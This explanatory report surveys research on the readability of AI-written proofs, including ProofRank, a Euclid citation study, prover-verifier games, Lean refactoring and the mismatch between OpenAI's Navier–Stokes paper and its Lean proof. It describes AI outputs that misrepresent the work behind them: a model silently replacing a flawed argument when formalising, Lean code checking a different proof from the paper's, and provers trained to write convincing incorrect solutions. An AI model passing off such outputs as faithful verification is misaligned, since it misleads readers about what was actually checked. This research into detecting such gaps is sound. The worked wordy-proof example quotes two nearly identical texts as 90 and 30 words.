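In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their systems had solved all six problems of that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das reported full marks for four other models. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report, reports that agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked those four, and that only the two Chinese systems went through the official process.

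None of these reports quotes a grader on how the proofs read, and no 2026 equivalent of Dolinar's comment about Gemini's "clear, precise" solutions has been found. Some people who tried to read the 2025 proofs did comment on them. Colin Fraser, whose reaction appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought a Gemini proof was good but rather hard to read, and found OpenAI's proof of the same problem "impenetrable".

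Xiaohongshu's method could have affected how its proofs read. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* reports that the developers built a program around the model to generate proofs repeatedly and use tools to evaluate and improve them. Revision might make a proof tidier, but it might also lengthen the proof if the model answers each objection by adding a sentence. DataNorth also notes that the model Xiaohongshu released in August is not the version that scored 42.

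*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by the AI coding tool company Cline, reports how eight models did on the six problems, and Cline says it has published all their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, where each total is the sum of the model's best marks over several attempts. Two other language models marked the solutions without knowing who had written them. The post gives marks and prices but doesn't discuss style, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5 lost its one mark for an error or for an unclear step. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the gold threshold for about 12 cents, far less than the cost of an expert's time to read the proofs.

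### How ProofRank compares proofs

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared the proof style of 13 models on 382 competition problems, a benchmark they call ProofRank. They chose problems with a definite answer, such as a number, because correctness is then easier to check, but the models still had to write full proofs. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, checked each answer and then whether the proof was complete. Petrov and colleagues compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it correctly.

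When they tried dropping this rule, the ratings of Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only about a third of the problems, rose sharply on every measure because its wrong solutions tended to be simple, high-level arguments. The ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases. Human markers face the same difficulty, since a wrong proof can look simpler than a right one.

Three of the five measures describe a single proof, and conciseness is the only one of these that has a formula. The same gpt-oss-120b shortens a proof as much as it can without changing the argument. The compressibility ratio of the proof p is then

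C(p) = number of words in p ÷ number of words in the shortened version.

Only English words count, so formulas and numerals make no difference.

Problem 1 of IMO 2026 gives a small example. It starts with 2026 whole numbers greater than 1 on a blackboard. A move picks two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and with their least common multiple divided by gcd(m, n). For example, 6 and 10 become 2 and 15. Part of the problem is to prove that the moves must end. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, begins with the observation that a move permanently adds a 1 to the board if m and n have no common factor. A wordy proof based on this might read:

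> Let d = gcd(m, n). A move divides the product of the numbers on the board by d. If d > 1, the product falls. If d = 1, the board gains a 1, which no move can remove. Each case can happen only finitely often, so the moves must come to an end.

The same argument fits into much less space:

> Let d = gcd(m, n). A move divides the product of the numbers by d. If d > 1, the product falls. If d = 1, the board gains a 1, which no move can remove. Each case can happen only finitely often.

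The long version has 90 words and the short one has 30, a ratio of 3, so two-thirds of the words could be cut without losing any of the argument. An expert would probably prefer the short version, but a beginner may be glad to know at the start what the product is for. Petrov and colleagues likewise do not treat a low ratio as better for every reader.

The ratio allows for problems that need long proofs. A ten-page proof with nothing to cut would have a ratio of 1. Two proofs tie if their ratios differ by at most a tenth of the larger ratio.

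gpt-oss-120b judges *computational ease* and *cognitive simplicity* by comparing two correct proofs of the same problem and choosing between them. Computational ease means avoiding brute-force algebra, long calculations and case checking. Cognitive simplicity depends on how advanced the techniques are and how many non-obvious connections the reader must make.

The remaining measures describe a model's behaviour over several attempts. *Diversity* is the variety of methods among the correct solutions in four attempts at the same problem. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of correct solutions that use method i. This is 0 when all the correct solutions use the same method, and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they are split evenly between two. *Adaptivity* is the ability to solve a problem by a requested method, which matters to a student who knows only certain techniques.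 The models received 445 such requests, based on methods in human solutions.

### Which models write the most readable proofs?

Petrov and colleagues turn the comparisons into ratings. If one model's rating is D points above another's, the chance that its proof wins a comparison is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D/400)),

with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 242 points therefore means winning about 65% of the time, and a lead of 1,800 points means winning about 99% of the time.

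| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
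| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 1463 | 1215 | 1098 | 1253 | 1067 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.1% | 1383 | 1064 | 1098 | 1179 | 999 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1345 | 1151 | 1145 | 1194 | 1168 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 1407 | 990 | 1184 | 1129 | 1031 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 1117 | 1260 | 1247 | 1094 | 1025 |
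| Qwen3.5 | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs have an average ratio of 3.51, so more than two-thirds of their words are unnecessary. Like the wordy proof above, they keep restating the goal, spell out each step at length and repeat the result at the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the lowest ratio, 1.43, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.46.

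The table includes none of the systems that took part in IMO 2025, but it does include older and newer models from the same companies. OpenAI's ratio fell from 1.93 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 1.46 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. DeepSeek's fell from 2.39 for V3.2 to 1.43 for V4-Pro. Google's rose from 2.39 for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 to 2.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The table doesn't show a general improvement in simplicity either. DeepSeek's newer model has a slightly higher rating for cognitive simplicity than its older one, but OpenAI's and Google's newer models have lower ratings than their older ones.

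A low ratio could also reflect the clipped style of OpenAI's 2025 proofs, since a proof that already omits articles and verbs has little left to cut. The ratio alone therefore can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol writes compact textbook prose or private notes.

Better problem solvers don't consistently write more readable proofs. Petrov and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and adaptivity, which is unsurprising because only correct attempts count towards adaptivity. For the other measures, the correlations with accuracy are between 0.2 and 0.4. With 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results are compatible with no relationship. Both the most concise models and the two wordiest are very accurate. Qwen3.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table but the fourth-highest rating for computational ease, apparently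 because it looks for elegant ideas in geometry where other models calculate.

Petrov and colleagues also grouped the proofs by method and compared them with human solutions from public sources. On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions used a method missing from the human collection, and 31% of the human solutions used a method that no model had used. For GPT-5.4's geometry solutions, the share with no human match was 47%. Models often solve geometry problems with coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry, as OpenAI's model did in 2025 with its 300 lines of algebra. In number theory they tend to use obscure results from the literature. The human collection is incomplete, so the models' unmatched methods are not necessarily new, but readers who learned from typical human solutions will find them less familiar.

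### What happens when the prompt asks for a different style

The ratings describe how models write when nobody asks for a particular style. Petrov and colleagues then gave 11 of the models extra instructions, and the table shows the median effects. Each win rate is against the same model without the instruction and comes from the rating formula. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Instruction | Rating change | Win rate | Accuracy change | Largest accuracy loss |
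|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | +66 | 54% | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Harder to follow | −262 | 34% | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Less computation | +250 | 65% | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| More computation | −181 | 39% | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Shorter | +634 | 83% | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Much shorter | +1114 | 94% | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Models can easily cut words when asked, but they are much less able to simplify an argument. Proofs written under an instruction to be easier won only slightly more than half the time, although asking for harder proofs had a clear effect. Perhaps the models already choose the simplest argument they can find, and only a better idea would help.

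Brevity also reduced accuracy the most. Under the stronger instruction, models skipped important steps or stated them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31.7 points of accuracy, possibly because it had so little padding to remove. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had plenty, lost only 6.8 points. But Gemini 3.7 Flash is also wordy and lost 19.9 points, so wordiness doesn't fully explain the difference.

Most of these losses are probably real, because the checker wrongly rejected only three solutions in a sample of 200. Some could still come from the checker mistaking a terse step for a gap. The milder request for brevity gave more than half of the improvement with half the loss in accuracy, and it did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro any less accurate.

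The models still differed when they all received the same instruction, and their order mostly stayed close to the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the least concise model under both requests for brevity.

Asking for several methods in one answer raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39. But it reduced the number of correct solutions from 2.20 to 1.73 out of four.

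### Can a model judge how readable a proof is?

ProofRank depends on gpt-oss-120b to shorten, compare and check the proofs. To test the model's judgments, three of the paper's authors and an outside annotator with IMO-level experience also compared pairs of proofs. Its choices matched the authors' 85% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82% of the time on computational ease, about as often as people agreed with one another. The model doesn't seem to be biased towards its own proofs, since they rank near the bottom for cognitive simplicity.

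Two annotators agreed only 58% of the time on which proof was more concise, where chance would give 50%. They explained that proofs were often wordy in different ways, so the verdict depended on which kind of wordiness a person noticed. The compressibility ratio matched their judgments 60% of the time, while choosing the shorter proof matched them only 42% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio of 3.51 is so extreme that this uncertainty hardly matters, but small differences between models are weak evidence of a difference readers would notice.

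The annotators also judged insight, meaning whether a proof introduces ideas that a reader could use elsewhere. This is close to what makes a proof understandable rather than just checkable. The annotators agreed well on insight, but ProofRank doesn't rate it, and its correlation with cognitive simplicity was only 0.28. A model whose proofs rate well on cognitive simplicity may therefore teach a reader very little.

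### Euclid's theorems in the models' own words

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined which earlier results a proof relies on. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. This ancient Greek textbook builds up geometry and number theory from definitions, postulates (such as the assumption that a straight line can join any two points) and common notions (such as the rule that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other).

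Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proofs of propositions from Euclid three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement and a list of what it could cite, but not the human proof. They then compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

They measured the overlap between two proofs' citations with the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of things that the two proofs cite, it is

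J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

the number of items in both sets divided by the number of items in at least one. If Heath cites four theorems and a model cites the same four plus four definitions, J is 4/8, or 0.5.

The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues describe the models' style as "building from the ground up", because a model often goes back to the earlier material from which a theorem follows, where a human author cites the later theorem itself. In a different setting, Aryal found that OpenAI's Lean proofs also reuse less of their earlier work.

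| | Mean words per proof | Citations per proof | Theorem citations per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's text | 314 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 10.6 | 6.3 |

The citation figures here are approximate averages, calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper. Astra's proofs are only a fifth longer than Heath's but contain more than twice as many citations, about one every 35 words compared with one every 77. Fable's proofs are more than twice as long as Heath's. These lengths don't show a simple trend towards shorter or longer proofs, since Fable 5.1 and Astra are both newer than Opus 4.6.

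### How much of the difference comes from the instructions?

Li and colleagues told the models to end each proof with a list of every element used. Heath had no such rule and left many obvious definitions and common notions unstated. A modern student proving the same propositions under the models' instructions would probably also list many definitions.

On average, Opus cites about 3.6 more items per proof than Heath, and about 2.5 of them are definitions, postulates or common notions. If Opus had cited everything in Heath's proofs and added more, the overlap would have been around 4.1/7.7, or 0.53. The actual overlap is 0.37, so Opus also left out things that Heath cites. But comparing this with the 0.68 overlap between Opus runs is unfair to Heath, because those runs all used the same model and instruction. Li and colleagues found the same overall pattern across different models, but they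 had no second human author to show how much two people's citations overlap.

To reduce the effect of the list, they repeated part of the analysis with theorems only. Opus still tended to cite theorems from further back in the book than Heath did. Where Opus took a different route from Heath, about 45% of the theorems that only Opus cited were ones that Heath's proof ultimately depends on. This supports the idea that models return to earlier material, but it is not conclusive. Heath may leave some theorems unstated too, and a late proposition depends on so many earlier ones that a random choice of theorems would include some of them.

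Classifying the arguments gives a clearer picture, because listing more definitions doesn't change a proof's main steps. An AI judge found that about 27% of Opus's proofs took a different route from Heath's. The rest reached the same key intermediate conclusions, usually with more or less detail. The share of different routes was 35% for Astra but only 7% for Fable. Two of the paper's authors checked 18 of Opus's different routes and agreed with the judge on all of them, though they considered four borderline. So the models all tend to cite basic material, but they vary in how often they find different arguments. All of them had probably seen Euclid's proofs in training, so they might depart further from human arguments on unfamiliar problems.

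Proofs most often took a different route from Heath's where his proof is long. For Opus, the share of different routes rose from 10% among the propositions with the shortest proofs to 69% among those with the longest. Long proofs offer more choices, and they are also where a reader most needs a familiar argument.

### Why citing definitions can help a reader

Li and colleagues give Proposition 18 of Book V as an example where Heath and the AI proof share no citations. In modern notation, the proposition states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. For example, 2 : 3 = 4 : 6, so 5 : 3 = 10 : 6.

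The proof in Heath's text is by contradiction. Suppose (a + b) : b equals (c + d) : x for some x smaller than d. An earlier theorem then gives a : b = (c + d − x) : x, so c : d also equals (c + d − x) : x. But c + d − x is greater than c, so another theorem implies that x is greater than d, a contradiction. The case where x is greater than d is similar. The proof is short because it cites three earlier theorems, but it also assumes that a suitable x exists.

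The AI proof uses Euclid's definition of equal ratios, in which a : b = c : d means that for all positive whole numbers j and k, ja is greater than, equal to or less than kb exactly when jc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than kd. A direct proof can be very brief. The inequality j(a + b) > kb is the same as ja > (k − j)b. If k is greater than j, then by the definition this holds exactly when jc > (k − j)d, which is the same as j(c + d) > kd. "Equal to" and "less than" work in the same way. If k is not greater than j, then j(a + b) > kb and j(c + d) > kd are both always true.

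Many modern readers would find this easier than Heath's version, because they need only one definition and can see why the result holds. Li and colleagues expect frequent references to distant results to make proofs harder to read, and they may well be right about long proofs that rebuild several theorems. But the number and distance of the citations aren't enough to determine how readable a particular proof is.

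### Can prompting change this habit?

Li and colleagues tested four prompt variants on Astra, using all 465 propositions. In one, they told it to prefer established theorems over basic material. The effect was negligible, with an average change of about 0.05 standard deviations, where even 0.2 counts as small. This is less surprising if the model still has to list every definition it uses, because it needs those definitions even when it prefers theorems.

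Another change gave Astra an external table with the wording of theorems from earlier books, and its overlap with Heath increased by about 0.2 standard deviations. This suggests that the wording may not have been readily available in the main experiment, so a model might have used a definition because it was easier to look up. But that explains only a little of the habit of citing definitions, since 42–48% of Astra's citations still went to definitions, postulates and common notions.

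ProofRank's larger effects from prompting don't contradict this result, because a model asked for fewer words can present the same argument differently, whereas one asked to rely on later theorems has to find a different argument.

### What a test with readers would involve

ProofRank's annotators chose which of two proofs they preferred on each measure, and the experts in the Euclid study checked for errors and compared arguments. Neither study tested how well these readers understood the proofs. Both groups had mathematical training, although the models' extra detail would probably help beginners most.

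Petrov and colleagues suggest having school students, undergraduates, teachers, competition coaches and research mathematicians compare proofs in separate groups. They would also record each reader's level of study and mathematical tradition, which affect what notation is familiar and how much detail a proof needs. The comparisons would show which proofs each group prefers. To measure understanding, readers would also complete tasks such as finding a missing step or applying a proof's idea to a related problem.

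## Can a system be made to write or rewrite proofs that people can follow?

Asking a model for an easier proof made little difference in the ProofRank tests, but developers can also build a system that reasons in human steps, train a model to write for a weaker checker, or rewrite a finished proof. Each approach has produced more readable text, though mostly on problems easier than olympiad problems. A rewritten proof may also contain a different argument from the one that a program checked.

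### Programs that reason in human steps

Timothy Gowers, who marked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, had earlier helped to write a program whose proofs read like a mathematician's. Its guiding rule, described in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013), is that it may do nothing that a good human mathematician wouldn't do. This rules out large searches, so Ganesalingam and Gowers restricted the program to routine problems, which a mathematician can solve without going back to try something else.

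One of these problems was to prove that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if every point x in it has some room on all sides, meaning that there is a positive distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is also in the set. For example, let A be the numbers between 0 and 3, and B the numbers between 1 and 5. The point 2.5 has room of 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, so it has room of 0.5 in the overlap.

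The program begins with a point x in the overlap of A and B and deduces that x is in both sets. Since both sets are open, all points within some distance η of x are in A, and all points within some distance θ of x are in B. The program now needs a distance δ that works for both sets. It postpones choosing one, instead of trying out candidates, and works out that δ must be no greater than η and no greater than θ. It then gets the answer, the smaller of the two, from a library of standard problems.

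The system tries its moves in a fixed order, roughly from safe to risky. Splitting "x is in the overlap" into two facts can do no harm, so it comes near the start. Replacing "open" with its definition comes later, because it can rule out a shorter argument. Postponing the choice of an object such as δ comes last, because people also treat it as a last resort.

Each kind of move has its own sentence pattern, such as "since" followed by some facts and then a new fact. The program fills in the patterns in the order it made the moves. The resulting draft is clumsy because it states most facts twice, once when the program derives them and again when it uses them. A second pass merges sentences and replaces many repeated reasons with "therefore". The same proof always produces the same text, so Ganesalingam and Gowers could not pick the best of several versions.

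Because every sentence comes from a move, the text also records how the program found the proof. Ganesalingam and Gowers insisted on this, pointing out that a program could find a proof by a quite inhuman process and hide that process behind a pleasant write-up.

To test the program's write-ups, they asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five of the same problems, without telling them why. Gowers posted all fifteen proofs on his blog in random order and asked readers to comment on them and score them for clarity and style. None of the readers suspected that a program had written any of the proofs, but they preferred the human versions for most of the problems.

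Some of their complaints were about notation, or about the program's failure to restate its goal after unpacking a definition. Readers also disliked how it explained its choice of δ. A textbook would simply state the right δ, much as the textbook proof of x² + y² ≥ 2xy began with (x − y)² without explaining why. So explaining where an idea came from can annoy readers who find the idea obvious.

In a second post, Gowers revealed that a program had written one of the three proofs of each problem, and invited readers to vote on which one. At least 300 people voted on each problem. Roughly half chose correctly, and slightly under half of those who did said they were certain. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so readers could tell the difference, but not well. The program's proofs also all ended with "we are done", which gave readers an unintended clue.

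These problems were well within the reach of other programs of the time. For harder ones, Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to produce two texts, a finished proof and an account of how it was found. But their method requires people to write down every kind of move in advance, and it forbids backtracking. An olympiad contestant usually has to try several approaches, and AlphaProof relies on search even more heavily.

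### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers don't specify a language model's proof steps in advance, but they can change what they reward in training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems. When they first rewarded only correct answers, the model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible.

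Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. People judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training. This makes it more plausible that a similar reward caused the odd style of OpenAI's 2025 olympiad proofs.

Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training goes through several rounds:

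1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. The new prover's solutions join the examples for the next verifier, which starts afresh.

The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. If the verifier rewarded confident prose regardless of correctness, the sneaky prover would learn to write confident but incorrect arguments, and the next verifier would train on them.

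The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with its other solutions to the same problem. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions and the verifier scores them. Let v be a solution's score minus the batch average. If v is positive, a helpful prover receives v for a correct solution and −v for an incorrect one, while a sneaky prover receives the opposite. If v is zero or negative, either prover receives −1.

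Suppose a helpful prover writes a correct but obscure solution with v = −0.2. That solution receives −1, while an incorrect but mildly convincing one with v = 0.5 receives −0.5. The rule can therefore penalize obscurity more than an error. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because training went less well when they put correctness first.

Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems than that model but fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax".

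They suggest avoiding the tax by separating the chain of thought from the solution. The model could then reason in whatever notation works best, and only the final text would need to satisfy a checker. This would suit olympiad systems, which already work for hours before writing a proof.

The game also produces a prover that is good at writing convincing mistakes. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and people caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. The value of rewarding convincing proofs therefore depends on how well the verifier catches errors. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Better settings might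 have fixed both problems.

This approach is harder to apply to olympiad proofs than to arithmetic problems. Each arithmetic problem had a single known answer, so a program could label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier. For a proof, a grader has to judge the argument itself, and even good graders accept some persuasive but wrong proofs. People also need more than 45 seconds to judge an olympiad proof.

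The game also rewards solutions that can be checked, whether or not people can understand them. A small verifier could presumably accept the hundreds of lines of algebra in OpenAI's geometry proof if each line followed plainly from the last.

### Rewriting a finished proof

People have been turning formal proofs into English since at least the 1980s. Ganesalingam and Gowers quote a proof that there are infinitely many primes, produced by a 1987 program by Felty and Miller. It repeatedly justifies steps "by modus ponens", the rule that Q follows from P and "if P, then Q". Formal proofs use this rule constantly, but a mathematician wouldn't bother to mention it.

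Lean proofs are just as awkward to translate. A literal translation of AlphaProof's script for Problem 2 would begin with "We use induction on 12". For each `nlinarith` call, the translator could only write that an inequality follows from the listed hints, without showing how. A good translator would have to drop the induction and work out the missing algebra. The result would be a new text that the kernel can't check.

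Rewriting a Lean proof as another Lean proof is safer, because the kernel can check the result again. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in four phases. It illustrates the beginning of the process with a proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s, where s ∩ t is the overlap of the sets s and t. The original proof shows that every x in s ∩ t is in t ∩ s, and then repeats the same three lines for the opposite direction.

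In the first phase, the system cuts out such pieces and turns each into a temporary theorem. In the second, it groups similar pieces and designs general helper statements to replace them. Here the two pieces are the same except that s and t are swapped, so one helper can replace both. In the third phase, the system proves the helpers. In the fourth, it rewrites the original proof to use them, deletes the temporary theorems and adds explanatory comments.

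Fu and colleagues compared this with a standard refactoring command for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both methods rewrote machine-written proofs of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and a language model scored the results. In the table, "Helper statements" refers to how natural and general the helper statements are.

| | Standard command | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
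| Helper statements, 96 PutnamBench proofs | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Human readability, 96 PutnamBench proofs | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Words removed, 96 PutnamBench proofs | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Helper statements, 12 Putnam 2025 proofs | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Human readability, 12 Putnam 2025 proofs | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Words removed, 12 Putnam 2025 proofs | 8.3% | 4.5% |

A model gave the readability scores, though the row names suggest that people did. In a check on 28 problems, the model chose the same winner as a human review 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Both methods ran on the same model, but Proof-Refactor also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the gain may come from Gemini.

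On the Putnam 2025 proofs, Proof-Refactor removed fewer words than the standard command and still scored higher. This fits the expert reviews in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), a case study of a largely AI-written Lean project in advanced geometry. Counting lines of code exposed redundancy in that project, but the reviewers did not find short code a reliable sign of quality. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent had defined special cases where a human designer would have started with the general construction. Proof-Refactor would not repair this, because it adds helper statements and leaves existing definitions unchanged.

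Other tools and guides focus on smaller repairs. *ProofJudge* (2026) tests whether models can review contributions to mathlib. In one example, a contributor had proved from scratch a fact that mathlib already contained, and a single line could replace the proof. Every model judge marked the longer version down. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) gives its agent written strategies, such as proving an argument once as a lemma if several branches repeat it. Aryal found this kind of reuse lacking in OpenAI's Lean library.

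*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) also advises choosing, for each step, the tactic that does exactly what its plain-English description suggests. For example, a line that only restates a known fact in another form should use the rewriting tactic, so that readers don't look for a new idea.

Such repairs would help more with AlphaProof's script for Problem 2 than with its case analysis for Problem 6, because a tool that extracts pieces of a proof can't recover a general fact that the proof never states.

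Another option is to leave the machine's proof unchanged and find a human proof to read beside it. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) proposes ways to measure the distance between proofs, and suggests retrieving the nearest proof that people understand. A reader who knows the short argument with ab + 1 could use it as a guide to AlphaProof's script for Problem 2. For Problem 6, even the nearest human proof may be too different to help.

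### Does the rewritten proof keep the argument?

A faithful rewrite keeps the original proof's argument as well as its conclusion. Lean can't enforce this, because it treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a proposition from Book I of Euclid's *Elements*: if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and cuts off a piece DB equal to AC. He then shows that triangle DBC equals triangle ACB, which is absurd because DBC is only part of ACB. A much quicker proof uses the fact that the triangle matches its own mirror image, with B and C exchanged, so AB equals AC. Lean will accept this mirror argument even if someone asked for Euclid's proof.

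Mao and colleagues list five conditions that a faithful formal proof must meet:

- The pieces into which they divide the written proof cover all of it, in order.
- Each piece makes only one claim.
- The formal version of each claim, and of each assumption behind it, has the same meaning as the original.
- The formal claims appear in the same order as the written ones.
- Any theorem that the text cites appears in the formal proof before the claim it supports.

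A script checks the first, fourth and fifth conditions, and a human expert checks the other two. The PISTIS system sets up this skeleton of claims, then proves them one at a time. It is not allowed to change the skeleton to make the work easier.

Mao and colleagues tested PISTIS on 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid. To compare its output with LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization of Book I, they recruited 14 researchers and students who knew Lean and geometry. The reviewers saw Euclid's text alongside both formal versions of a proposition, in random order and without knowing which was which. Across 30 propositions, they gave PISTIS an average of 4.52 for following Euclid's steps, compared with 3.68 for LeanEuclid. They thought PISTIS represented the textbook better in 73.2% of comparisons and preferred it overall in 62.2%.

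The smaller margin in the overall preference suggests that readers care about more than faithfulness. In LeanEuclid's versions, one automated tactic often covers many of Euclid's sentences, which makes them shorter. The study can't show how well PISTIS would work on an olympiad proof, because Euclid writes in small steps and usually cites what he uses, while a terse AI proof may pack several claims into one line without citing the results it uses.

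Faithful formalization also checks the original text for gaps and errors. Euclid says "let AB be greater" and never treats the case where AC is greater, so PISTIS has to prove that this case follows by symmetry. Across the three books, Mao and colleagues recorded 50 gaps and two wrong citations, one of which uses a proposition about bisecting an angle to justify bisecting a line. PISTIS also refuted an AI-written proof by showing that a supposed right angle was not one. An ordinary proof search would have missed the mistake because it would have proved the theorem in some other way.

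Mao and colleagues don't claim perfect faithfulness. A formal proof can't mirror the written one exactly because it has to fill the gaps, and their conditions leave out whatever the writer intended but did not express. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) points out that a person who formalizes a proof also has to use mathlib's existing definitions, which may not match the ideas in the proof even when they lead to the right theorem.

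### The Lean proof beside OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. It published a paper in English and a Lean proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the two don't match.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) first show how this can happen with a school-level example. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the claim, even though the English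 proof it was given is wrong.

This result is unsurprising if a system may revise its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it matches the English proof. The system must therefore depart from the English proof to succeed if that proof contains an error, and it may depart even from a correct proof if another argument is easier to formalize.

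Bastounis and colleagues examined two estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper. One bounds the first m derivatives of a solution to an equation in terms of the derivatives of the equation's source term. The bound requires m + 4 of these source derivatives in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean version.

The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a sum with 1/k⁴, while the paper uses 1/k³. Both arguments break the source into waves, and each derivative of the source that they control shrinks the contribution of a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k. Taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m of these factors, and solving the equation uses up one more. The paper controls m + 4 derivatives, which leaves m + 4 − m − 1 = 3 factors, so each wave contributes about 1/k³. In two dimensions there are roughly k waves of frequency about k, so together they contribute about 1/k², and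 the sum of these over all k is finite. The 1/k⁴ in the Lean proof requires m + 5 derivatives.

This difference may be harmless, because the source has derivatives of every order. But a result that requires five derivatives is weaker than one that requires four, so Lean has not checked the estimate in the paper.

The other mismatch is more fundamental. The paper bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure using only the size of a velocity. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, so its bound also depends on how sharply that velocity changes from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

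Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

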